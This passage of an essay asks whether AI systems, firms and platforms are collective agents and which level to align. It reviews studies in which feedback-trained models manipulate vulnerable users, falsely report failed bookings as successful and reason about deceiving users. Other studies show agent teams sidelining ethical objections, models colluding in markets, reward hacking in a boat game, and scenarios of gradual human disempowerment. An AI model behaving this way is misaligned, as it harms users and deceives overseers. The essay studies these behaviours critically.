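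In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) reach a similar verdict by a different argument. They liken large models to markets and bureaucracies, and deny that the likeness makes any of them an agent. All three compress information. A market price reduces a vast amount of information about costs and wants to one number, so buyers can manage without the details. Government statistics similarly condense information about a population, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chat assistant for help with a job application is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the people who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues think we imagine an agent instead because anything on this scale is hard to think about clearly.

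In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi restate the view that the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. They largely agree with Runciman about when modern organisations transformed human life, but disagree with him about whether those organisations were agents. They hold that markets and bureaucracies, like current AI, have nothing that one could reasonably call intentionality.

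The comparison works well for a model that answers a question, and Farrell and colleagues are surely right about markets, since nothing in a price acts as a goal. The comparison is less convincing for bureaucracies. A tax office compresses information about taxpayers, but it also adopts policies, acts on them and revises them when they fail, so it could be both a social technology and an agent. The comparison also doesn't fit Mythos 5 very well. The model may have learned about deception from human writing, but trying to deceive a particular maintainer doesn't give anyone access to that writing. Farrell and colleagues allowed that later systems might be more like agents.

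In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to other things, in particular social settings, rather than a property a model could have. On their view, the historical question is when people began treating machines as agents, and the answer would vary from place to place. They also warn that companies may call their models agents to escape blame for what the models do. The warning is sensible, but the theory makes it hard to explain how an attribution could be wrong. For example, if a whole village treated a volcano as an angry agent, that would not help anyone predict its eruptions.

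### Comparing firms with AI systems

If companies were early AI systems, centuries of experience with them might help people deal with the newer kind. How much it helps depends on how similar the two are.

Computers calculate far faster than organisations of people. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3 needed about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to summarise a short essay. Someone who took ten seconds over each operation and worked 40 hours a week would need around 500 million years, and a company with a million such clerks would need about 500 years. An organisation of people could run a language model in principle, but no company could ever have done it in practice. Organisations can, however, keep up a task for decades. A pension fund may have to keep a promise for 60 years.

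Companies are also harder to copy than Runciman's comparison with machines suggests. A restaurant chain can copy its manual for a new branch, but it has to find and train new cooks, whereas engineers can copy a model exactly. The copies have the same weaknesses, which matters when they check one another's work. Suppose three people review every contract, and each misses one faulty contract in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one faulty contract in a thousand. If the reviewers are instead copies of one model that overlook the same faults, together they will miss one in ten, as many as a single reviewer would.

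A company's members have their own ambitions, compete with each other, and may disagree about the company's purpose. List argues that these conflicts don't stop the company from being an agent, as long as observers still need to refer to its goals to explain its behaviour. A language model has no members who could disagree, but it isn't perfectly unified either, since rewording a prompt can change its answer.

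Companies depend on human members in a way that AI systems don't, and those members can refuse to act. Hillis observes that an employee could once decline to apply a company policy that made no sense or was unkind. This is becoming harder as companies write their policies into software, so an employee who wants to help a customer may be unable to. Runciman says that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change this.

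Some writers go further and describe companies as superintelligent. The economist Glen Weyl sees superintelligence "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining a collective superintelligence as many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general fields. Existing companies fall short by definition. He also observed that collectives do best at problems that people can split into parts and solve separately, such as building a spacecraft.

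Chess is harder to divide among many people. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after hearing suggestions from strong young players. Yudkowsky has argued that corporations are a poor model for superintelligence because they have few of the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous. No company is better than the best human at every kind of thinking, and outsiders can often see a large company making a mistake.

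An example from Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky is more favourable to Hillis. It took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to devise a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. No unaided person can do this, and presumably no crowd could either. People and computers together could, which fits Hillis's description of organisations as hybrids, although the computers did the part that was beyond human ability.

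These limits weaken the argument that people already know what living with superintelligence is like. People have had centuries to adapt to corporations, but corporations are slow and hard to copy, and their staff can refuse to cooperate. We can learn little from that experience about a system with none of these limits. Companies can still be agents despite them, since a dog can't play chess at all and is an agent on most accounts.

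### When AI agents take over a firm's work

Companies have begun to arrange AI agents into teams of planners, solvers, reviewers and managers. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls such a team a partial analogue of a human organisation. The agents divide up work, coordinate and follow routines, but they have no jobs, loyalties or moral responsibilities. A reviewer agent checks a contract because of its prompt, tools and permissions, not out of professional pride.

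Liu compared seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated tasks, and also ran real language models on work such as software repair and legal review. Arrangements that imitated human organisations often did worse, because agents lost information when they passed work on, repeated one another's errors and created more output to check. Arrangements in which the agents shared a lasting record of the task did better. Liu's measure of efficiency was:

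efficiency = quality × chance of success ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

Cost includes checking and management as well as computing, and λ is the weight given to it. If λ is 0.1, a single agent that scores 0.8 for quality, succeeds 80% of the time and has a cost of 1 unit has an efficiency of 0.64 ÷ 1.1, or 0.58. A committee of agents that scores 0.9, succeeds 85% of the time and has a cost of 5 units has an efficiency of 0.765 ÷ 1.5, or 0.51, so the single agent is the better choice even though the committee does better work.

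The simulation partly reflects Liu's assumptions about the overhead of handing over work, so the runs with real models are better evidence. If the result holds up, a firm that replaces its staff with AI agents will probably not keep its old structure. A shared record and a set of permissions might replace the committees and layers of management that French and List had in mind.

An insurer with 1,000 employees could gradually hand their work to AI agents until ten people are left, and then only the owner. List expects the boundaries between kinds of hardware to blur as technology augments social systems. The insurer with ten people is an example, because it may still meet his three conditions even though computers do most of its reasoning. If only the owner remains and decides everything that matters, the firm has no agency beyond the owner's, as in Roth's case of the charismatic leader.

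If the owner merely collects the profits, the AI agents run the firm. Whether the firm is then a collective agent depends on whether they are agents themselves, because Brouwer and colleagues require at least some of a collective's elements to be agents. List would probably say that they are, while Barandiaran and Almendros would deny it. The answer also depends on whether the AI agents count as many or as one. A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions and information are not very different from one program that runs a thousand times. Copies with different tasks, tools and evidence are more plausibly separate contributors.

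Even an insurer with no staff would depend on people, because its policies would bind it only if customers, banks and courts accepted an AI agent's signature as the company's. On Ludwig's account, an institution consists largely of this kind of acceptance. The insurer would therefore still be a social institution, but these people would do none of its reasoning, so its hardware in List's sense would be electronic rather than human.

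What the remaining people do matters more than how many there are. The insurer still runs partly on social hardware if ten people set its policies and regularly overrule its AI agents, but hardly at all if a thousand people approve all the software's proposals.

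## Do these collectives pursue goals that their participants do not share?

An insurer can raise its prices even if most of its staff think it shouldn't. Existing theories can explain this because the staff accept that the board sets prices. A platform's users have not accepted any such arrangement. If YouTube and its viewers form an agent, that agent could have a goal that very few viewers would choose.

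Evidence that a collective pursues a goal its participants don't share would have to show that they reject the outcome when asked. It isn't enough that they never thought about it. The players of the ESP game, for example, didn't set out to label pictures, but they had little reason to object. As with any goal, the system would also have to keep producing the outcome when its usual means stop working.

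The owner's interests might fully explain what looks like a collective goal. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till sells them to parents who would rather it didn't, and if a law bans sweets there, it will try the end of an aisle. This is an ordinary conflict between a shop and its customers, and we don't have to suppose that together they form an agent that wants children to eat sweets. A collective goal becomes a serious explanation only if the owner's wish for profit, the measure the designers chose and unintended side effects cannot explain what happens.

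### What Twitter promoted and what its users wanted

Social media companies usually rank posts by engagement, or how likely a user is to react to them. In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of ranking gives people what they say they want.

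In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had picked for each person, hiding them from view while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and reported what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

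The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings vary. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
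| Hostility towards a political opponent's side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that a tweet from the ranked feed expressed more anger than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time.

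Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but slightly disliked the political tweets it selected. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The gap between what people did and what they said they wanted was therefore modest and mainly concerned politics.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. This weakens the claim that Twitter promoted hostility against its users' wishes, since many of them seem to have objected only to hostility toward their own side.

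We can explain the result without a collective agent. Twitter's engineers had chosen to rank by engagement, and a company that sells advertising gains when people stay longer. The audit also took just one snapshot of each feed, so it couldn't show whether the ranking would have kept promoting anger under different conditions.

### Arguments, hostility and X's feed

A later study of X, as Twitter has been called since July 2023, suggests why its ranking departs from users' wishes. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label the basic values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values each user professed. Their measure was a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

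The correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, although it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

Epstein and colleagues think the explanation may lie in replies. People mostly like and repost what agrees with their values, but they often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the study, but the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction had the weight of a like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total:

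(6.8 × 27) ÷ (6.8 × 27 + 93.2) ≈ 66%

X applies its weights to predictions, not to recorded reactions, so this is only a rough guide.

Epstein and colleagues describe a possible loop in which people argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they argue again. They have not tested this experimentally. If they are right, users help sustain the loop, but the clash of values is an unintended effect of the weight designers gave to replies. Engineers could test this by lowering that weight. If the feed still favoured values that users reject, but through a different mechanism, a collective goal would become more plausible.

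In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 X users install an extension that could reorder the posts in their feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile political posts far down some users' feeds in one experiment and added more of these posts to other users' feeds in a second. Each experiment had a separate control group that kept its usual feed.

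Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Neither change in exposure had a significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts.

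These findings suggest that hostility is a side effect of X's ranking, rather than its goal or a very useful way to increase engagement. But the experiment could have missed a small loss of engagement, which might matter a lot to a company of X's size. If there is no loss, profit doesn't explain why X shows hostile posts. Perhaps X ranked political posts highly because people react to politics, and some of those posts were hostile.

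In the largest of these field experiments, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 SD. Their views on policy and current events, such as the investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, also became more conservative, by 0.12 SD. People who switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in their views.

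Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The effect therefore outlasted the algorithm's involvement, but nothing in the system worked to restore it, so it lacked the kind of persistence that a goal requires. Users had also chosen to follow these accounts, and nobody asked whether they objected to the change in their opinions.

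Neither switch affected how people felt about the opposing party. This result qualifies the other two studies of Twitter and X, which found short-term effects on such feelings. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments on YouTube. Even a platform that promotes division may therefore produce little of it, at least over a few weeks.

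Some audits use fake accounts instead of real users. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with fake accounts that had first watched Democratic or Republican videos. They collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks and found that these were not symmetric between the two kinds of account. This is good evidence of a skew, but because fake accounts have no wishes, it can't show that the skew conflicts with what participants want.

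### Models that learn to please their users

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 resulted partly from training on real users' ratings. A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had shown in simulations that such training could produce much worse behaviour.

The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. Here, the gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rated it highly when it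 encouraged them.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everybody else sensible advice. A simple example shows why. Suppose honest advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable ones, while encouragement pleases 10% and 90%. The average approval is then:

- honest advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
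- encouragement for gameable users only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

The sensible majority doesn't protect the minority, because a model that can tell them apart can please both.

The model also found new ways to get approval when the researchers blocked old ones. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination. This change of method is better evidence of a goal, in this case approval, than anything in the studies of Twitter and X.

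When the researchers let a model trained in the therapy setting reason on a hidden scratchpad, its reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, almost always justified as being for their own good. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect what the models had learned.

But the manipulation appeared even though language models had generated all the ratings, so the agent that sought approval did not include any users. A learning program and a reward that manipulation can increase are enough to explain the behavior. Williams and colleagues had chosen that reward, as the designers of a commercial chatbot would.

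Later work shows that models can also earn approval without manipulation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of different sizes in three of the same settings, with half the users gameable. Their method compares several of a model's own answers to the same message, so the model can learn only from answers it was already fairly likely to write. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when giving advice about a risky step such as taking up smoking (0.81) and when answering political questions (0.72).

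In the therapy setting, the larger models had learned to give safe answers that earned high ratings. All the models were therefore optimizing for approval, but whether they manipulated people to get it depended on their abilities and the situation. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would manipulate people.

Companies have also tried this kind of training on real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can give to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and added its prediction to their existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users:

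| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in the rate of Love reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

As the training put more weight on reactions, the chatbot's tone became more bubbly and its helpfulness scores fell. When the weight was too high, the model began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Meta didn't want this, and it is hard to believe that users did. Nobody chose this outcome, but the weight the designers set explains it, and they could reduce the effect by lowering that weight.

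*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of commercial chatbots, found several reasons why users' reactions are a misleading signal. For example, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while exchanging pleasantries, so a model can learn that pleasantries earn approval. The developers stopped training directly on predictions of users' reactions and used them only to help choose among candidate answers. Nothing in the system resisted this change, even though users' habits had helped to cause the problem.

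### Misconduct in teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents allow a more direct test, because researchers can give the same job to one agent working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude Opus 4.1 model.

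Ten tasks, based on real cases brought by US regulators, involved a consultancy whose agents emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide had achieved by discriminating against some borrowers. The other two tasks were for a team of programmers. One was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible, using a set of articles in which the false ones tended to be more popular. The other was to decide cheaply which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

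The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy, the researchers judged ethics by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, the single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical.

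Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the agents' messages. When a manager divided up the work, agents assigned only to search the web or project revenue tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan. When an agent did object, the others often ignored it, dropped it from later emails, and went ahead with the proposal.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a collective that pursues something its members reject. The same model behaved better alone than in a team, and the team worked around members who stood in its way. Across 90 teams of different sizes and shapes, the gap between behavior alone and in a team didn't depend much on structure, and adding reviewers was not enough to close it.

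However, the goal of business success came from the client's request. The team lost an ethical restraint on how to pursue it, which looks more like a side effect of dividing the work than a new goal. Shen and colleagues could test this by writing the ethical limits into every agent's instructions. A team that had merely overlooked the limits should then behave more ethically, while a team with a contrary goal would try to evade them.

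The result also varied by model. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in two settings and stayed the same in the third. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, as it scored low for ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Working in a team is therefore not enough to cause misconduct.

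It is also unclear whether these agents had goals that the team could override. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a planner, an executor and a reviewer who exist only to produce some code have no objectives of their own, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. If so, Shen's consultancy is less like a firm that overrules its staff than like one agent whose judgement gets worse when its work is divided. This seems a little too strong, because the agents who objected were applying principles from Anthropic's training of the model, not from the team's task.

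Groups can also develop preferences that their members don't seem to have. Lee and colleagues describe work by Ashery and others in which language models repeatedly interacted until they settled on a shared convention. The groups developed strong biases towards one option even though individual models appeared unbiased.

A simple example shows how a collective could pursue a goal that its participants do not share. Suppose many agents meet in pairs and each says A or B. At first, each agent is equally likely to say either. After a mismatch, the agent who said B switches to A 60% of the time, while the agent who said A switches to B only 40% of the time. Each mismatch then adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 supporters of A on average, and a large population will almost certainly end up saying A. Testing only the agents' first choices would reveal no bias.

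In this example, the bias was already present in how the agents responded to disagreement. The population has no goal of getting everyone to say A, and the agents have no objection to saying it. A group bias that doesn't appear in a particular test of individuals is therefore weak evidence of a collective goal, though it is a good reason to test groups as well as individuals.

Lee and colleagues also cite simulations in which language models divided up a market without instructions to collude. Market incentives explain this fairly well, since each agent was competing for its own benefit and collusion can be profitable for every seller. The outcome would be bad for customers, but it served the participants' own goals.

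### When users coordinate

People who dislike what a learning system does can sometimes change it by changing the data they give it. Ordinary clicks rarely have much effect on popular searches, but a small group can have a large effect if its members agree on what to do. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved a minimum level of success for such a group in 2023. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates and extends the result.

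Suppose a video site trains a program to sort videos by subject, using the titles and subject labels that people give their uploads. A group wants the program to classify any video with a small star in its title as science. Its members put a star in their own titles and label their videos as science, whatever they are about. Let:

- a be the group's share of the uploads used for training
- u be the share of other people's uploads that already have a star
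- d be the largest lead that another label has over "science" among those starred uploads, from 0 to 1.

If the program always picks the label that its training data best supports, the share of ordinary videos that it would classify as science once they had a star is at least:

1 − ((1 − a) ÷ a) × u × d

Say the group provides 1% of uploads and 0.1% of other uploads have a star. In the worst case, where d is 1, the guarantee is:

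1 − (0.99 ÷ 0.01) × 0.001 × 1 ≈ 90%

The group succeeds because its starred videos outnumber everyone else's by about ten to one. A smaller group can make up for its size by coordinating on a rarer symbol. If the group provided only 0.1% of uploads, the guarantee would fall to almost nothing, but choosing a symbol ten times rarer would bring it back to 90%.

The members have to follow the plan accurately, though. Karan and colleagues tested a program that predicts suitable careers from CVs. Members of the group had to insert a particular character every 20 words. When enough of them used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place, success could fall from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group that provided 0.25% of the CVs and made mistakes in 10% of them did better than a group twice the size that made mistakes in 40%.

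Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), two groups that each succeeded almost every time on their own could succeed only about 25% of the time when they acted at once. In the same paper's simulations of groups that changed their ratings to promote or demote films on a recommender, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

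These results show that users can steer a system's output without changing its goal. The program in the video example still learns to match its training data, and the group succeeds by exploiting this. Similarly, if Epstein and colleagues are right about replies, X's users could probably see fewer posts they hate by agreeing to stop arguing with them. The ranking would still optimize for engagement, and only X could change that.

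The campaign may be a better candidate for a group agent than the platform together with all its users. Its organisers can choose a signal, tell members how to use it, correct their mistakes and switch to another signal if the site blocks the first. If the campaign is the agent, its participants share its goal, because they joined to pursue it.

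## What should be aligned: the model, the firm or the whole collective?

Users of X can change which posts its ranking shows them, but not what the ranking rewards. To change that, someone could retrain the software, change how X's managers run the company, or change the conditions under which all such companies compete. Each option reflects a different view of which system should be aligned, meaning that its goals and behaviour should fit the interests of the people it ought to serve.

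| | What to change | Usual methods | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning the model | What a trained model aims at and does | Rewards, retraining and tests | Whose wishes the model carries out |
| Aligning the firm | What the organisation rewards and permits | Pay, ownership and oversight | Rivals who profit from its restraint |
| Aligning the collective | How people, institutions and models affect one another | Regulation, market rules and agreements | Faults inside a particular model |

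Suppose a video site's recommender maximises watch time and can show a viewer either a rant about cyclists or a lesson on mending a bicycle. Viewers watch the rant for 12 minutes on average and the lesson for 8, so the recommender shows the rant. But only 30% of viewers later say the rant was worth their time, compared with 80% for the lesson.

### Changing the model

Most alignment research is about the model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that even some of the most prominent critics of AI development treat such research as the central answer to the risks of AI.

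The site's engineers could ask viewers afterwards whether a video was worth watching, and reward the recommender for their answers as well as for minutes. If w is the weight on the answers, the two videos score:

rant: 12 + 0.3w

lesson: 8 + 0.8w

The lesson scores higher if w is above 8. The engineers can first try this on a few thousand viewers and go back to the old version if something goes wrong.

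But the formula doesn't determine what w should be. The site's managers choose it, and if they wanted rants, a perfectly aligned recommender would still show them. The problem would be far more serious with an AI system powerful enough to dominate humanity. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that such a system would carry catastrophic risks even if it were fully aligned, because it would pursue the goals of some people. A few people with a near-monopoly on it could have far more power than anyone can get from present technology.

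Aligning models individually can also fail when they work together. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that agents that appear aligned in isolation may settle into collusion after communicating and dealing with one another repeatedly. Shen and colleagues' study of consultancy teams lends this some support, since the same model behaved less ethically in a team than alone.

### Changing the firm

The managers have a reason to keep w low. If advertisers pay by the minute, swapping the rant for the lesson costs the site a third of what it earns from that viewer. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's watch time will probably choose a w below 8, whatever the company promises in its mission statement.

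Economists have studied such conflicts for decades, because no employer can write a contract that covers everything. A farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas doesn't expect to owe them if a hurricane destroys the crop, but the contract may not mention hurricanes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the rewards people set for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't foresee every situation, and some of what they want is hard to measure. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program circled, collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

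One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's lessons is that paying for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test practice and less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics per repair encourages them to find faults that aren't there. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are mainly advising people who design AI systems, but the lesson applies at least as well to people who run a video site. The site could stop paying managers for watch time, because that reward can lead them to neglect whether people are glad they watched, which is much harder to measure.

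Another lesson is that when no contract can cover the most important decisions, it can be best for the person who makes them to own the proceeds. In the simplest case, the owner sells that person the business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine "selling" Facebook to its news feed algorithms, which would mean rewarding the algorithms for everything that Facebook's users and advertisers care about, not just for clicks.

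Directors also need information before they can use their authority. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from the capacity to decide in practice. The video site's board may have the right to overrule the recommender, but if the board sees only a monthly total of minutes watched, it won't know there is anything to overrule. Sending the board the viewers' answers as well would change the firm without changing the model.

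Even a site whose managers and software faithfully served its long-term profit would have little reason to prevent harm to people who are neither its viewers nor its advertisers, such as a cyclist whom an angry driver forces off the road. In economic theory, prices in a perfectly competitive market would reflect this harm if people could trade everything, including effects on third parties, but no such market exists. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a system can serve its shareholders' goals well and still be badly misaligned with the interests of other people it affects.

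Law and custom fill some of these gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her way, she walks round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she might have to pay for it or would feel ashamed of breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. A fixed rule about vases wouldn't be enough, because if the boxes contained urgent medical supplies, nobody would mind about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need norms from outside the reward function. If they are right, alignment depends partly on institutions that neither the model's engineers nor the firm's managers control.

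### Changing the whole collective

Suppose the site's managers sincerely want to show lessons, but the site has a rival. The table gives the site's monthly profit in millions of dollars, and the rival faces the same choice with the same profits.

| | Rival shows lessons | Rival shows rants |
|---|---|---|
| Site shows lessons | 5 | 2 |
| Site shows rants | 7 | 4 |

Each site earns $2 million more by showing rants, whatever its rival does. Both therefore show rants and earn $4 million each, although each would earn $5 million if both showed lessons. Replacing one site's managers with kinder people wouldn't change this, because the new managers would face the same payoffs.

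In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the computer scientist Andrew Critch (2021) calls this sort of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who is at the front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than one person to leave it. The same is true of the two sites, since one that gave up rants alone would lose $2 million, while both would gain if they stopped together.

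Critch is mainly concerned with a much larger process, illustrated in a story called the Production Web. In the story, companies adopt software that makes business decisions, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another until people can neither understand nor stop them, and eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. In one version companies automate managers first, in another they start with engineers, and in a third banks also automate to avoid being left behind. All three end the same way because competition keeps pushing companies to produce faster.

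Critch suggests two kinds of remedy and thinks both are probably necessary. One is to make every company and AI system strongly prefer not to push people aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of dealing with one another.

Critch declines to call these processes agents, arguing that it would cause more confusion than it was worth. This is sensible, and it shows that the case for aligning the larger system doesn't depend on collective agency. A regulator might still have to deal with the two video sites together, even though they are not a single agent that wants people to watch rants. For readers who disagree, Critch offers an informal definition, on which a process running on several agents is itself an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. The competition between the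 sites might well pass this test, which suggests that the test is too easy.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from the economy to other systems that people depend on. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over these systems without any single breakthrough in AI or any openly hostile AI system. Governments, for example, have needed people to pay taxes and fight wars. If machines did most of the work and the fighting, governments would have less reason to keep their citizens content, much as some states with large oil revenues neglect theirs today.

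How likely this is depends on how people respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that these scenarios combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination needs justifying, because people who were losing their jobs and influence might vote to slow the technology down while they still could. The speed of the change also matters. If a company grew 1% a year faster than an equal rival by ignoring human interests, it would take about 70 years to become twice as large, which would give a government plenty of time to notice. If automation raised that advantage to 20% a year, it would take about four years.

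Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time. They describe how a person's wish can get lost as it passes up through a series of organisations, even if each one does its own job well. Someone wants meaningful connection with other people, but the recommender records this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

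One of their proposals would change who pays the video site. An intermediary acting for thousands of viewers would negotiate a contract under which the site earned more when viewers' lives went better by their own standards. In the two-site example, this would raise the profit from lessons. But someone would have to measure how well viewers' lives were going, and the sites would have a strong incentive to influence the result.

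### Turning an outcome into rules

A regulator could solve the problem of the two sites by fining a site for showing rants. A fine of $3 million a month would reduce a site's profit on rants from $7 million to $4 million when its rival shows lessons, and from $4 million to $1 million when its rival shows rants. The site would then earn more from lessons in both cases, as it would with any monthly fine above $2 million.

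This is mechanism design, the branch of economics behind eBay's auction rules, and Critch sees avoiding harmful processes as a mechanism design problem. But Cristianini and colleagues point out that mechanism design covers only a few cases of what sociologists call the micro-macro problem, which is how to turn a desired outcome for a whole system into incentives for the people in it. Researchers have worked out solutions for strategic games, in which each player's gain depends on what the others do, but nobody has a general method for the other cases.

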